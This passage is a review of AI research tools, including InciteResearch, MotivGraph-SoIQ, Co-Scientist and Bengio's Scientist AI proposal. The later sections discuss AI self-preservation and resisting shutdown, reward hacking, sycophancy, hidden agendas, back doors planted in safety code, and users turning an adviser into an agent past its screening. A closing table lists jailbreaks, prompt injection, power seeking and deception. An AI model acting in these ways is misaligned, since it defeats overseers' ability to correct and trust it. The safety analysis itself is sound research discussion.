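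Yu and Qiu tested InciteResearch on TF-Bench, a set of 52 vague inspirations, which they made for this test. Another model, Grok 4.3, drafted the inspirations, and people revised them. The set covers four fields, including cancer prognosis and the attribution of extreme weather. For each field, ten inspirations hint at it and three do not. One without a hint, meant to lead to a climate study, is about luggage that would not fit until someone rearranged it. Two models scored the resulting proposals from 1 to 5. InciteResearch averaged 4.25 for novelty and 4.40 for impact, against 3.67 and 3.81 for a language model given the same inspirations with a simple prompt. It scored lower on feasibility, at 3.09 against 3.44. Two professors also rated 26 proposals on cancer prognosis without knowing which system had written them. The models' scores agreed moderately well with the professors' (a weighted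 kappa of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well than the professors' scores agreed with each other (0.75).

These figures somewhat overstate the system's advantage. The overall averages give the 12 unrelated inspirations, as a group, as much weight as the 40 related ones. If every inspiration counts equally, the lead in novelty shrinks from 0.58 to about 0.42. The scoring guide also included instructions for the judges to look for broken assumptions and for methods that follow necessarily from the problem, which are what InciteResearch is designed to produce. In the one comparison for which Yu and Qiu report the amount of text generated, their system generated about ten times as much as its rival.

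Yu and Qiu also removed parts of the system one at a time. Novelty fell from 4.25 to 3.73 without the opening questions, and to 3.50 without the stage that breaks assumptions, in which the researcher takes no part. These results do not fit well with their description of a finished proposal as "a clarified form of what the researcher may already know tacitly". Novelty was highest for the unrelated inspirations, and a researcher whose remark about luggage led to a climate study probably did not already have that study in mind, even tacitly.

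Yu and Qiu did not measure human understanding in this experiment. Each inspiration was a pair of prepared paragraphs, so they had no researcher whose grasp of the problem they could compare before and after. They could test their claim by having real researchers use the system, then asking them to defend the proposal without it and to say whether they recognise the idea as their own.

A more modest project comes closer to such a test. In *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI*, Degen (2025) planned to compare two chatbots for German students training to teach biology. One is a tutor, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that uses Socratic questioning to help them develop research questions. The other has no teaching instructions. Students read a short text, on bats for example, and draft a research question before they see either chatbot. They then refine it with their assigned chatbot and write another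 question about an unfamiliar topic. Experts score the questions without knowing which group wrote them.

The tutor's instructions draw on a checklist from medicine, in which a good question names a population, an intervention, a comparison, an outcome and a time period. Suppose a student asks whether ultrasound generators reduce bat deaths at wind farms over six months. She has left out the comparison. An ordinary chatbot could rewrite the question for her, but the tutor might ask how she would know that deaths would not have fallen without the generators.

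Degen predicted that the tutor group's questions would score lower than the chatbot group's, because AI systems already write questions that experts rate highly, but he expected the tutor group to do better on the unfamiliar topic. If both predictions hold, anyone who judges the two chatbots by the quality of the finished questions will choose the one that teaches less. *Beyond Automation*, by Degen and Asanov, reports a controlled experiment of this kind with 65 student teachers. In a summary of the work, Degen (2026) lists stimulated reflection and motivation to think independently among the survey outcomes, and initial irritation among the interview themes. Students' reports about their own thinking are weaker evidence of understanding than the task on an unfamiliar topic.

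### One AI questions another

*MotivGraph-SoIQ* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) leaves the human researcher out of the dialogue. Language models often stick to their first idea when they review their own work, so the system divides the job between two agents, a "researcher" that develops an idea and a "mentor" that questions it.

The researcher agent uses a network of problems, challenges and solutions that a language model extracted from 8,625 machine-learning papers. It explores the entries near its topic and searches the literature. It also draws random entries from elsewhere in the network and tries to apply them to its topic, much as engineers modeled data routing on the trails of ants. The mentor then asks how the idea goes beyond earlier work, which tools could carry it out and why it should succeed. The mentor suggests no answers and does no research. The researcher agent either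 defends the idea or returns to the literature and revises it. At the end, the mentor accepts or rejects the result, and the system discards rejected ideas.

Lei and colleagues ran the system on 100 topics from papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. A model trained on reviewers' comments scored the ideas, and people scored a selection of them. In the table, the model's score comes first and the human score second.

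| Source of the ideas | Novelty | Experiment | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotivGraph-SoIQ | 8.39 / 6.45 | 8.64 / 6.70 | 8.70 / 6.70 |
| The same system without the mentor | 7.45 / 5.70 | 7.76 / 5.50 | 8.08 / 5.70 |
| Published ICLR papers | 6.97 / 7.08 | 8.16 / 7.36 | 7.81 / 8.05 |

The mentor seems to help. Without it, the human scores fell by 0.75 to 1.2 points, even though the researcher agent could still revise its own ideas. But the mentor also filters out bad ideas, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from its questions.

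The model rated the ideas above the published papers on all three measures, but the human judges rated the papers higher on all three. There is good reason to trust the human judges more, because when Lei and colleagues checked their model against real reviews, it scored 0.56 at telling strong motivation from weak, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human judges also rated the system only slightly above rival idea generators. The paper's introduction mentions a 7.98% gain in novelty as rated by people, but the system scored 6.45 and the next-best system 6.40, a difference of less than 1%.

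One of the ideas shows what the mentor can miss. For a study of attacks on AI agents, the system proposed removing components one at a time to measure how much each contributes to security. Lei and colleagues point out that the components often depend on each other so closely that removing one may stop the whole agent from working, which would make the measurement meaningless. An engineer who had built such an agent would probably have asked about this first.

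Lei and colleagues did not measure human understanding either, and their design gives people little opportunity to develop it. The researcher agent defends and revises the idea, and a human receives the finished version. The system is therefore an adviser to the human, even though it produces its advice through Socratic dialogue.

### Experiments on thinking before accepting AI advice

None of these three projects shows that questions make researchers less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. The best evidence comes from simpler experiments on "cognitive forcing", designing a system so that people cannot accept its advice without some thought. Such a system might delay its advice, or show it only after people have committed to their own answer.

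In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who used cognitive forcing designs accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions than people who saw the suggestion together with an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues asked people to judge whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. People spotted flawed reasoning more often when the AI turned its explanation into a question than when it simply gave the explanation.

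Later tests have shown limits to these findings. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The designs failed most clearly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Explanations have also had mixed results. Across five studies with 731 people, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. That condition is hard to meet in research, where checking a claim can mean running another experiment.

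People do check when the material is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims and asked whether they would use each verdict or do more research, a choice much like the one between accepting and deferring. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. They named this evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it sounded certain. They looked at it less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed poor. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, people who had to follow links to outside sources did so only 22–28% of the time. A tool that put the relevant passage beside each citation would therefore make the fourth step of PAUSE much easier.

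Celik and Al-Hashimi cite research on cognitive forcing in support of their protocol, but that research supports it only in part. In the strictest designs, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. A researcher who pauses at a decision gate has already seen the AI's answer and may have been working with it for days. By then she may struggle to think of an alternative that she would have found easily at the start. She could guard against this by writing down her own hypothesis before she opens the conversation, as Degen's students draft a question before they use the chatbot, but PAUSE does not require it.

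### The missing trial

Nobody has yet tested PAUSE. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe the trial it needs, in which researchers at different career stages work on tasks with known flaws. One group uses the protocol, a second uses AI without restrictions, a third follows a generic checklist, and a fourth waits for as long as the protocol would have taken. The fourth group matters because any benefit of PAUSE might come from the delay rather than the questions. The trial would count how often participants carry forward false premises, unsupported citations or poorly founded recommendations that the experimenters planted.

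Such a trial could borrow methods from other experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, measures how often people keep a correct answer when the AI gives a wrong one. A trial of PAUSE should also measure how often people give up a wrong answer for a correct one, since a protocol that made researchers reject all AI advice would score perfectly on planted errors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) varies whether people receive advice on the first six decisions and then observes how they treat it on the last two. A trial with the same structure could show whether people who have practised PAUSE remain careful once nobody tells them to pause.

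Counting planted errors would not measure understanding. In their companion paper, Celik and Al-Hashimi add that researchers should be able to explain, apply and revise their work after losing access to the AI. They also want evaluators to record the time it takes to maintain the map and the work it creates for supervisors.

### What the questions cost

The most obvious drawback is interruption. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI that drafted Socratic questions for pupils. One tutor said that pupils quite often became frustrated and lost all interest in the problem, so the tutor had to override the AI. Researchers are more patient than schoolchildren, but they can also switch to a chatbot that just answers. Pausing only at decision gates reduces the interruptions, but the researcher must then notice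 when she has reached a gate, which is difficult when a guess turns into a premise during a long conversation. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that the software could propose a pause and let her postpone it.

The pause can also become a formality, since a researcher in a hurry can fill in all five steps in two minutes or ask the AI to do it. Celik and Al-Hashimi foresee this and propose judging a pause by the check it records, along with that check's result and limits. But they concede in the companion paper that the record may hide a superficial check, and that a polished diagram can make a weak argument seem authoritative. Having a colleague pick one entry a month and ask to see the underlying data would deter superficial checks better than a longer form.

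Researchers may also come to depend on AI for the questions themselves. PAUSE allows an AI to suggest challenges, and in the other two systems the AI asks all the questions. Such suggestions can be valuable, for instance to a biologist who has never heard of mycoplasma. But objections that arise in the same conversation as the idea may share its premises, and a researcher who always gets her objections from the AI gets no practice in raising them. Celik and Al-Hashimi themselves want long-term studies of whether the protocol builds independent judgement or "a more elaborate dependency on AI".

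Evidence from teaching is mixed. *SocraticAI* (2025) describes a programming course in which students had to think through a problem before the AI would help. Over three weeks, their questions changed from complaints that the code did not work to precise queries about one part of it, and several students said the system was training them to ask better questions. They had the system throughout, so this does not show that they would keep asking precise questions without it. In *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026), students in a research-methods course used a model as a Socratic partner, but mainly to confirm what they already thought, and their scores on a standard test of critical thinking did not improve.

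The biologist could reduce this dependence by writing down her own objections before she asks the AI for more. That way she stays in practice and can still learn about mycoplasma. She can also see which objections she missed and whether she misses fewer over time.

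## Google's Co-Scientist: an AI that proposes and scientists who choose

A researcher can compare her own ideas with an AI's if the AI's list is short enough to read. Google's Co-Scientist proposes research hypotheses and can score thousands of them before a scientist sees any. Google DeepMind (2026) presents it as a "dedicated partner", and Nature Asia reports that its developers say a scientist would always be in the loop. In all the published laboratory tests, scientists helped choose what to test. How much influence they had depends on how the system generates and ranks its hypotheses.

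### From a research goal to a ranked list

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the procedure with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. A scientist asks for a new hypothesis about how chemical changes to the nuclear pore, the gateway into a cell's nucleus, might cause the disease. She can attach hundreds of papers and state what her laboratory is able to do. The system turns her request into criteria, which by default require a hypothesis to fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe.

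Several agents then work in a repeating cycle. They all run on Gemini, Google's family of language models, but have different instructions. A *Generation* agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, some of them through simulated debates between experts. A *Reflection* agent discards obviously flawed ideas, checks the rest against published work, and breaks some of them down into assumptions that it examines one by one. When Gottweis and colleagues gave this agent ideas that were already in print, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without a literature search and 2.38 with one.

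A *Ranking* agent then compares hypotheses in pairs. It puts the leading ones through a simulated debate of several turns and compares the weaker ones more briefly. The results feed into Elo ratings, which chess players use. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the standard version, the expected score of hypothesis A against hypothesis B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. With $K = 32$, a hypothesis gains 16 points for beating an equal but about 24 for beating one rated 200 points higher.

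An *Evolution* agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining, simplifying or repairing them. The original stays in the tournament alongside each new version, so a bad revision cannot displace a good idea without beating it. Finally, a *Meta-review* agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. If the question of whether a drug can pass from the blood into the brain comes up in nine in ten reviews of ALS drugs, the system will raise it in all later reviews.

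The scientist can step in at five points. She sets the goal and can revise it after seeing some results. She can also review hypotheses herself and enter her own in the tournament. At the end, she selects from the ranked list. In the leukaemia study, a clinician wrote the request in less than an hour, and the final selection took about three hours.

### How good the ranking is

An Elo rating shows only how a hypothesis fared against others in the judgement of a Gemini model, so one hypothesis comes first even if all of them are poor. Gottweis and colleagues therefore checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time.

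The system did much worse on a test that was closer to real research than four-option questions are. In their supplement, Gottweis and colleagues describe 200 examples from biology papers posted after the model's training data ended. The system had to rediscover each paper's hypothesis while a filter kept the paper out of its search results. Its reviews barely distinguished correct ideas from incorrect ones, scoring 0.521, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.597 with guidance from the Meta-review agent. These scores measure the reviews rather than the tournament, but the system relies on its reviews to filter out wrong ideas.

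Co-Scientist also did less well with human experts than in the tournament. On 15 biomedical problems, its tournament ratings eventually rose well above those of the other AI models. For 11 of these problems, the experts who had set them ranked the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4, without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

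### Tests in leukaemia cells and liver tissue

Gottweis and colleagues then took some of the system's proposals into the laboratory.

| Test | What the experts chose from | Tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia: approved drugs | The 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 drugs | 3 reduced cell survival |
| Leukaemia: drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 drugs | 1 reduced cell survival |
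| Leukaemia: drug combinations | Combinations the system proposed | 7 combinations | Mostly synergy in one cell line, mixed in another |
| Liver fibrosis | The system's top-ranked hypotheses | 3 targets | Drugs against 2 reduced scarring |

The search for approved drugs began with 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer. The system scored about 40,700 drug-cancer pairs from 1 to 5, and only 1,778 (4.4%) scored 4 or 5. To reach the experts, a pair also needed evidence from a public database of experiments that disable genes in cancer cells, showing that the cancer almost certainly needs the gene the drug acts on. This check let through genes that every cell needs, so a drug that passed could be just as poisonous to healthy cells.

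Oncologists then chose five of the thirty top-ranked drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They favoured drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse. The most potent, binimetinib, is an approved melanoma drug. It worked at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar in every leukaemia cell line but one, while a non-leukaemia line responded only at much higher concentrations. An earlier trial had already tested binimetinib on its own in leukaemia patients who had had many treatments, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist proposed using it at the start of treatment instead.

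The researchers next asked the system for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and gave it neither the gene database nor expert feedback. Of the three drugs they tested, only KIRA6 worked. It reached half its maximum effect at 10 nanomolar in one leukaemia line, compared with 180 in the non-leukaemia line. Gottweis and colleagues see this 18-fold gap as a possible margin of safety. In a second leukaemia line the dose was 144 nanomolar, which leaves little margin, and in the other two it was 870 and 1,750. In those two, a dose strong enough to harm the cancer would have harmed the non-leukaemia cells first.

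In one cell line, the combined drugs mostly did more than their separate effects would predict. In the other, which has a mutation associated with resistance to chemotherapy, the drugs in some combinations worked against each other.

In the liver study, researchers looked for ways to treat fibrosis, or scarring. Co-Scientist proposed targeting three proteins that alter how cells package and read their DNA, and suggested drugs that act on these proteins. The team tried the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the lab. Drugs against two of the proteins reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already sold as a cancer treatment. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that vorinostat cut by 91% the changes in DNA packaging caused by a scar-promoting signal.

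Six of the eleven single drugs and targets held up, which is encouraging for a way of finding candidates that takes so few resources. But these tests don't show how much the system's ranking contributed, because they didn't include drugs that the system ranked low or drugs that the same oncologists would have picked from the 2,300 without it. A separate evaluation has a similar weakness. Nine specialists gave high ratings to 78 of the system's proposals for cancer drugs, but Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that an oncologist had already removed the implausible ones.

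These were also tests on cells in dishes, and a drug that kills leukaemia cells there may never reach a patient's bone marrow at a high enough dose. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people may mistake an experiment-ready hypothesis for a broader discovery. Gottweis and colleagues describe their cell experiments as a check on viability that cannot replace preclinical and clinical work.

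### The gene-transfer case

The best-known test of Co-Scientist involved a question whose answer a few people already knew. Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from mobile stretches of DNA. Some of these stretches, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), spread with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid (a protein shell that holds its DNA) and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The question was how cf-PICIs had come to exist in so many bacterial species.

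A group at Imperial College London had found the answer but not yet published it. The islands interact with the tails of many different phages, which lets them get into more kinds of bacteria. The researchers put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the mechanism they had found.

An obvious objection is that earlier papers and the question itself supplied much of the answer. The term "capsid-forming" means that these islands make their own shells, so they may have to get their tails elsewhere. Biologists have long known that the tail largely determines which bacteria a phage can infect. Anyone who combines these facts and asks how the islands reach new species has good reason to think of tails. The people who wrote the question also knew the answer, so they may have unintentionally left out distracting details.

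Gottweis and colleagues stress that the system had only minimal background information and that the finding was unpublished. This answers the suspicion that the system copied the result, but the published facts may still have pointed to it. Even so, an adviser that connects facts specialists have read separately but failed to combine is useful. The case is good evidence that Co-Scientist can do this, but weaker evidence that it can come up with an idea the literature does not already suggest.

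The London match is also a single case, and people retell it because it succeeded. The 200 examples from recent papers include failures, so they are a better guide to how often such matches happen. On those examples, an automated evaluation gave the system's best hypothesis for each problem an average score of 5.6 out of 10, up from 4.7 before the Evolution agent's improvements. Matches as close as the London one are therefore probably unusual.

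The London researchers could also recognise the right answer when they saw it, which users of the system normally can't. A group without the answer would have had to decide which of several plausible mechanisms deserved months of experiments. Co-Scientist proposed the mechanism in two days, but the group's own experiments established it.

### Who chose?

When a scientist tests the first hypothesis on the AI's list, whether she or the AI chose it depends on how she arrived at it. If she read all thirty proposals and rejected twenty-nine for her own reasons, she made the choice, even though the system also ranked that hypothesis first. If she would have tested whatever came first, the system's ranking determined the choice and she approved it. She tests the same hypothesis in both cases, so only changing the order of the list would reveal the difference.

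Gottweis and colleagues do not report how often their experts departed from the ranking. For the approved leukaemia drugs, the average rank of the five that the oncologists chose would be easy to interpret. It would be 3 if they had taken the first five of the thirty, and around 15.5 if they had ignored the order. For the drugs without earlier evidence, Gottweis and colleagues write that experts "reviewed and selected the top three", which could mean their three favourites or the first three on the list. In the liver study, the experts selected three top-ranked hypotheses.

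They spent three hours on thirty proposals, an average of six minutes each. An experienced oncologist can spot a known toxicity or a weak rationale in that time, but she cannot read the papers that a proposal cites. She would be relying on the system's summary for much of the supporting evidence.

An experiment could show how much the order matters by giving half the experts the list as the system ranked it and the other half the same list shuffled and without ratings. If both groups chose much the same drugs, the experts would be using their own judgement. If the first group chose mostly from the top of the ranking and the second did not, the system's advice would be closer to a decision.

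Even experts who ignored the order could choose only from what the system showed them. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), which retells a report in *Nature*, describes an extreme case. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Co-Scientist for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight it produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one, which was to glue together the clusters of proteins that switch on the MYC gene until the cell can no longer read the DNA. Pertl's supervisor had co-founded a company that was trying to do the opposite and dissolve such clusters. Her colleague Kalon Overholt said they had never thought of anything like it.

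Only one proposal was left at the end, so Pertl and Overholt had almost nothing to choose. They had their influence earlier, when they spent nearly an hour correcting the system's interpretation of the question. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug rather than the target, and as always switching genes on. Weeks later, Pertl repeated the request with the time limit and budget of a doctorate, and the system returned no viable hypothesis. Changing the constraints had changed the outcome more than any choice from the list could have. Both the correction and the constraints depended on what she knew about cancer biology and her own situation.

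Koskinen would not object to this use of opaque AI, since the evidence for a drug comes from the experiment. But while the laboratory will find out if the system ranks a useless drug near the top, nobody tests a good drug ranked near the bottom, so that mistake goes unnoticed. Such mistakes may be common, because the system's reviews barely separated right ideas from wrong ones on recent papers. Gottweis and colleagues ran most of their study on Gemini 2.0 and expect newer models to do better, but nobody would notice if those models ranked a good drug too low either. They also warn that such systems could make research more uniform, which would be worse if many laboratories used the same one.

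Scientists without Co-Scientist do not choose from every possibility either. No oncologist would work through 2,300 drugs by hand, and there would be no record of the ones she overlooked. Her shortlist would depend on what she had read and what her colleagues worked on. Pertl's laboratory might never have considered gluing the clusters together. Co-Scientist can therefore give a scientist better options but less say in how those options came about.

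Laboratories could check whether the ranking helps, at modest cost, by adding a few randomly chosen lower-ranked proposals whenever they test a batch of top-ranked ones. If the lower-ranked proposals did as well, the scientists would know that the ranking was not helping. Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, want researchers to disclose where AI contributed and at which decision points. For a ranked list, that should include the order in which the experts saw the items, which ones they picked and why they passed over the others. Outsiders cannot reconstruct this themselves because Google has published the system's prompts and an outline of its logic but not its full code.

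The system's role is already changing. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Samuel Schmidgall and a large Google team connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated reactor and used it to design a safer way of making an ultra-thin material. Gottweis and colleagues expect that it could eventually work in a closed loop with laboratory robots to propose hypotheses, test them and learn from the results. Robots could make it cheap to test low-ranked proposals too, but they would also make it easy to skip the three hours in which experts now decide what to test.

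## Scientist AI: a proposal for a system that answers but does not act

Co-Scientist may one day run its own experiments, but Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants researchers to have a powerful system that never does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own.

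Bengio and colleagues are concerned about AI agents that become more capable than people. They think such an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to output a probability. Removing one of the three might be enough, but they restrict both goals and affordances because agency comes in degrees.

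The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what caused the observations. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and uses those theories to estimate the probability that the answer is true. These probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers rated at 70% are true.

Language models learn from what people write, and people are sometimes mistaken or lying. A Scientist AI would therefore treat "someone wrote X" and "X is true" as separate statements. If a supplier's leaflet claimed a new batch of serum was as good as the last one, the system would record that the supplier made the claim and look for explanations of it. The claim may be true, or the supplier may just want to sell the serum.

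A user could ask the system to justify any step of an explanation in more detail. But Bengio and colleagues expect that the inference machine, a neural network, will often give answers more precise than any explanation it can offer. They compare it to a physicist who knows the theory of flowing water but judges by intuition where a stream will go. Scientists who used those answers as evidence would still face Koskinen's problem of relying on something nobody can fully follow.

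### Two theories about the slow cells

The system is meant to represent uncertainty by keeping several theories in play and weighting each one. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a theory $T$ after seeing data $D$ is

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

Here $P(D \mid T)$ is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and $P(T)$ is the theory's weight before the data are considered. Simpler theories start with more weight, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight.

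Suppose the biologist's cells have slowed again, but this time one flask on the old serum has slowed too. For simplicity, assume that the cause is either the new serum or a mycoplasma infection, and that the infection theory takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the serum theory's weight. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Serum | Infection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
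| Probability of the pattern of slow flasks | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Weight after the data (product ÷ 0.20) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Risk to other cultures if she moves the flasks | 0.02 | 0.7 |

She asks whether moving the flasks to a shared incubator would harm the other cultures there. The system averages the two theories' answers by weight, which gives $0.4 \times 0.02 + 0.6 \times 0.7 \approx 0.43$. The more likely theory alone would have given 70%, and the simpler theory alone 2%.

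A Scientist AI could also suggest experiments, favouring those that would reduce uncertainty most. Her uncertainty between the two theories is 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A mycoplasma test that detects 90% of infections and gives a false alarm in 5% of clean cultures would reduce this by about 0.59 bits on average. She runs the test and the result is negative, which raises the serum theory's weight to 0.86 and lowers the risk of moving the flasks to about 11%. If her laboratory accepts no risk above 5%, she should still leave them where they are, even though the risk would be only 2% if the serum theory were correct.

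The two weights add up to 1 only because she assumed there were no other explanations. If a faulty thermostat is to blame, both theories are wrong and the system's confidence is misplaced. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, since you can never be sure you have found them all. They suggest giving the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, which would stop it from overlooking old ideas, though it could still miss new ones. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

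### The safety case

The argument for keeping AI in an advisory role starts from how developers train current systems. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, may teach it to get the reward in ways nobody intended. An agent pursuing almost any goal also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would stop it from achieving the goal. Bengio told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI went on to kill billions of people.

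Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero (2025), to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero had $30 million and over a dozen researchers. In August 2025, LawZero announced a grant from the Gates Foundation and named drug discovery among the possible uses. Its main technical publication since then is a mathematical safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).

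The safety case depends on a training rule called "consequence invariance". Developers may adjust the predictor to explain a fixed set of data better, but may never select it for what happens after people read its answers. Training would therefore not reward the predictor for how people respond, whereas a chatbot trained on users' approval has an incentive to flatter them. The predictor could still predict the consequences of an action, including the release of its own answer. A separate program, the guardrail, would use those predictions to withhold any answer likely to raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

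Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in any group, and training made dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

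The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think so but no measurements. They argue that serious harm would get past the guardrail only if a predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible patterns of error would do this, and nothing in the training rewards a search for them. LawZero says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the paper proposes experiments to test these assumptions.

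Much of the system also remains to be built. The paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. People must still specify which harms the guardrail should prevent, a question Bengio and colleagues call very difficult.

The safety case covers only hidden goals, not deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, including those that come from too little data. Hardwig's layperson had two reasons to trust an expert, the expert's honesty and competence, and this argument concerns only honesty. A Scientist AI with no hidden goals could still be wrong about the serum, so researchers would have to test its predictions as they test AlphaFold's.

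### Can an adviser stay an adviser?

An adviser's answers can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose laboratories ask how likely a serum shortage is this winter. If the system says 10%, nobody stocks up and the risk is 10%. If it says 90%, everyone stocks up, which raises the risk to 90%. Either answer is accurate once people have heard it, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system should give.

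Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That makes the question well defined, but a buyer wants to know what will happen in the winter when everyone has read the forecast. In the safety case, a separate program instead chooses between self-fulfilling answers using a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the less harmful one. This is better because it makes the answer's influence visible, although whoever writes the rule then has some control over the serum market.

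More troublingly, the system might steer people deliberately because one of its theories contains a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues answer that an agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits would cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. They add that planning would use up computing power the system needs for accurate predictions, but they still want more research on this threat.

Even an honest adviser can influence research by what it leaves out. According to the summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. That may be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but a scientist can still lose years because her adviser never mentioned a good hypothesis, just as she can when Co-Scientist ranks a good drug too low.

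Users can also turn the adviser into an agent. Someone could write a short program that asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result back and asks again. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the system screen the questions and answers for danger. This works only if the person running the program leaves the screening on, and Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. In Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio also warns that even a safe method could do harm in the wrong hands.

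LawZero is also working on agents built on top of the predictor. It aims to keep their goals in separate code that people can read and check, rather than inside a neural network. This is a reasonable aim, but the safety case does not cover these agents, and a laboratory that used one would have a system that acts as well as advises.

The objection from competition is harder to answer, because companies want systems that finish tasks, and Bengio and colleagues themselves describe commercial and military pressure towards more autonomous AI. They reply that science does not need general agents, and cite AlphaFold's success. They also hope that a Scientist AI would need less data, because a compact theory of the world might supply practice examples. The rules of Go, for instance, fit on a page of code, and although playing well takes a large neural network, a program can use the rules to generate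 as many practice games as it needs. They also argue that countries will find it easier to agree to limit agents if they can get many of the benefits without them.

AlphaFold shows that a system without goals can be extremely useful for one task, but not that a laboratory whose staff approve and run each experiment can keep up with one whose agents work all night. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it also has to improve as the agents do. His proposal therefore depends partly on slowing the agents down, which he calls for in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

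### Agents that do safety research

The competition is toughest where experiments are quick and cheap, such as training a small AI model. Agents already carry out machine-learning research, and some developers want them to also work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Bengio and colleagues consider this especially risky because an untrustworthy agent could put an undetected back door in the code it proposes for a supposedly safe system.

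In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment failures that researchers already know how to measure. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Failure | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's belief at the expense of the truth |
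| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model has privately marked as false |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape the text |
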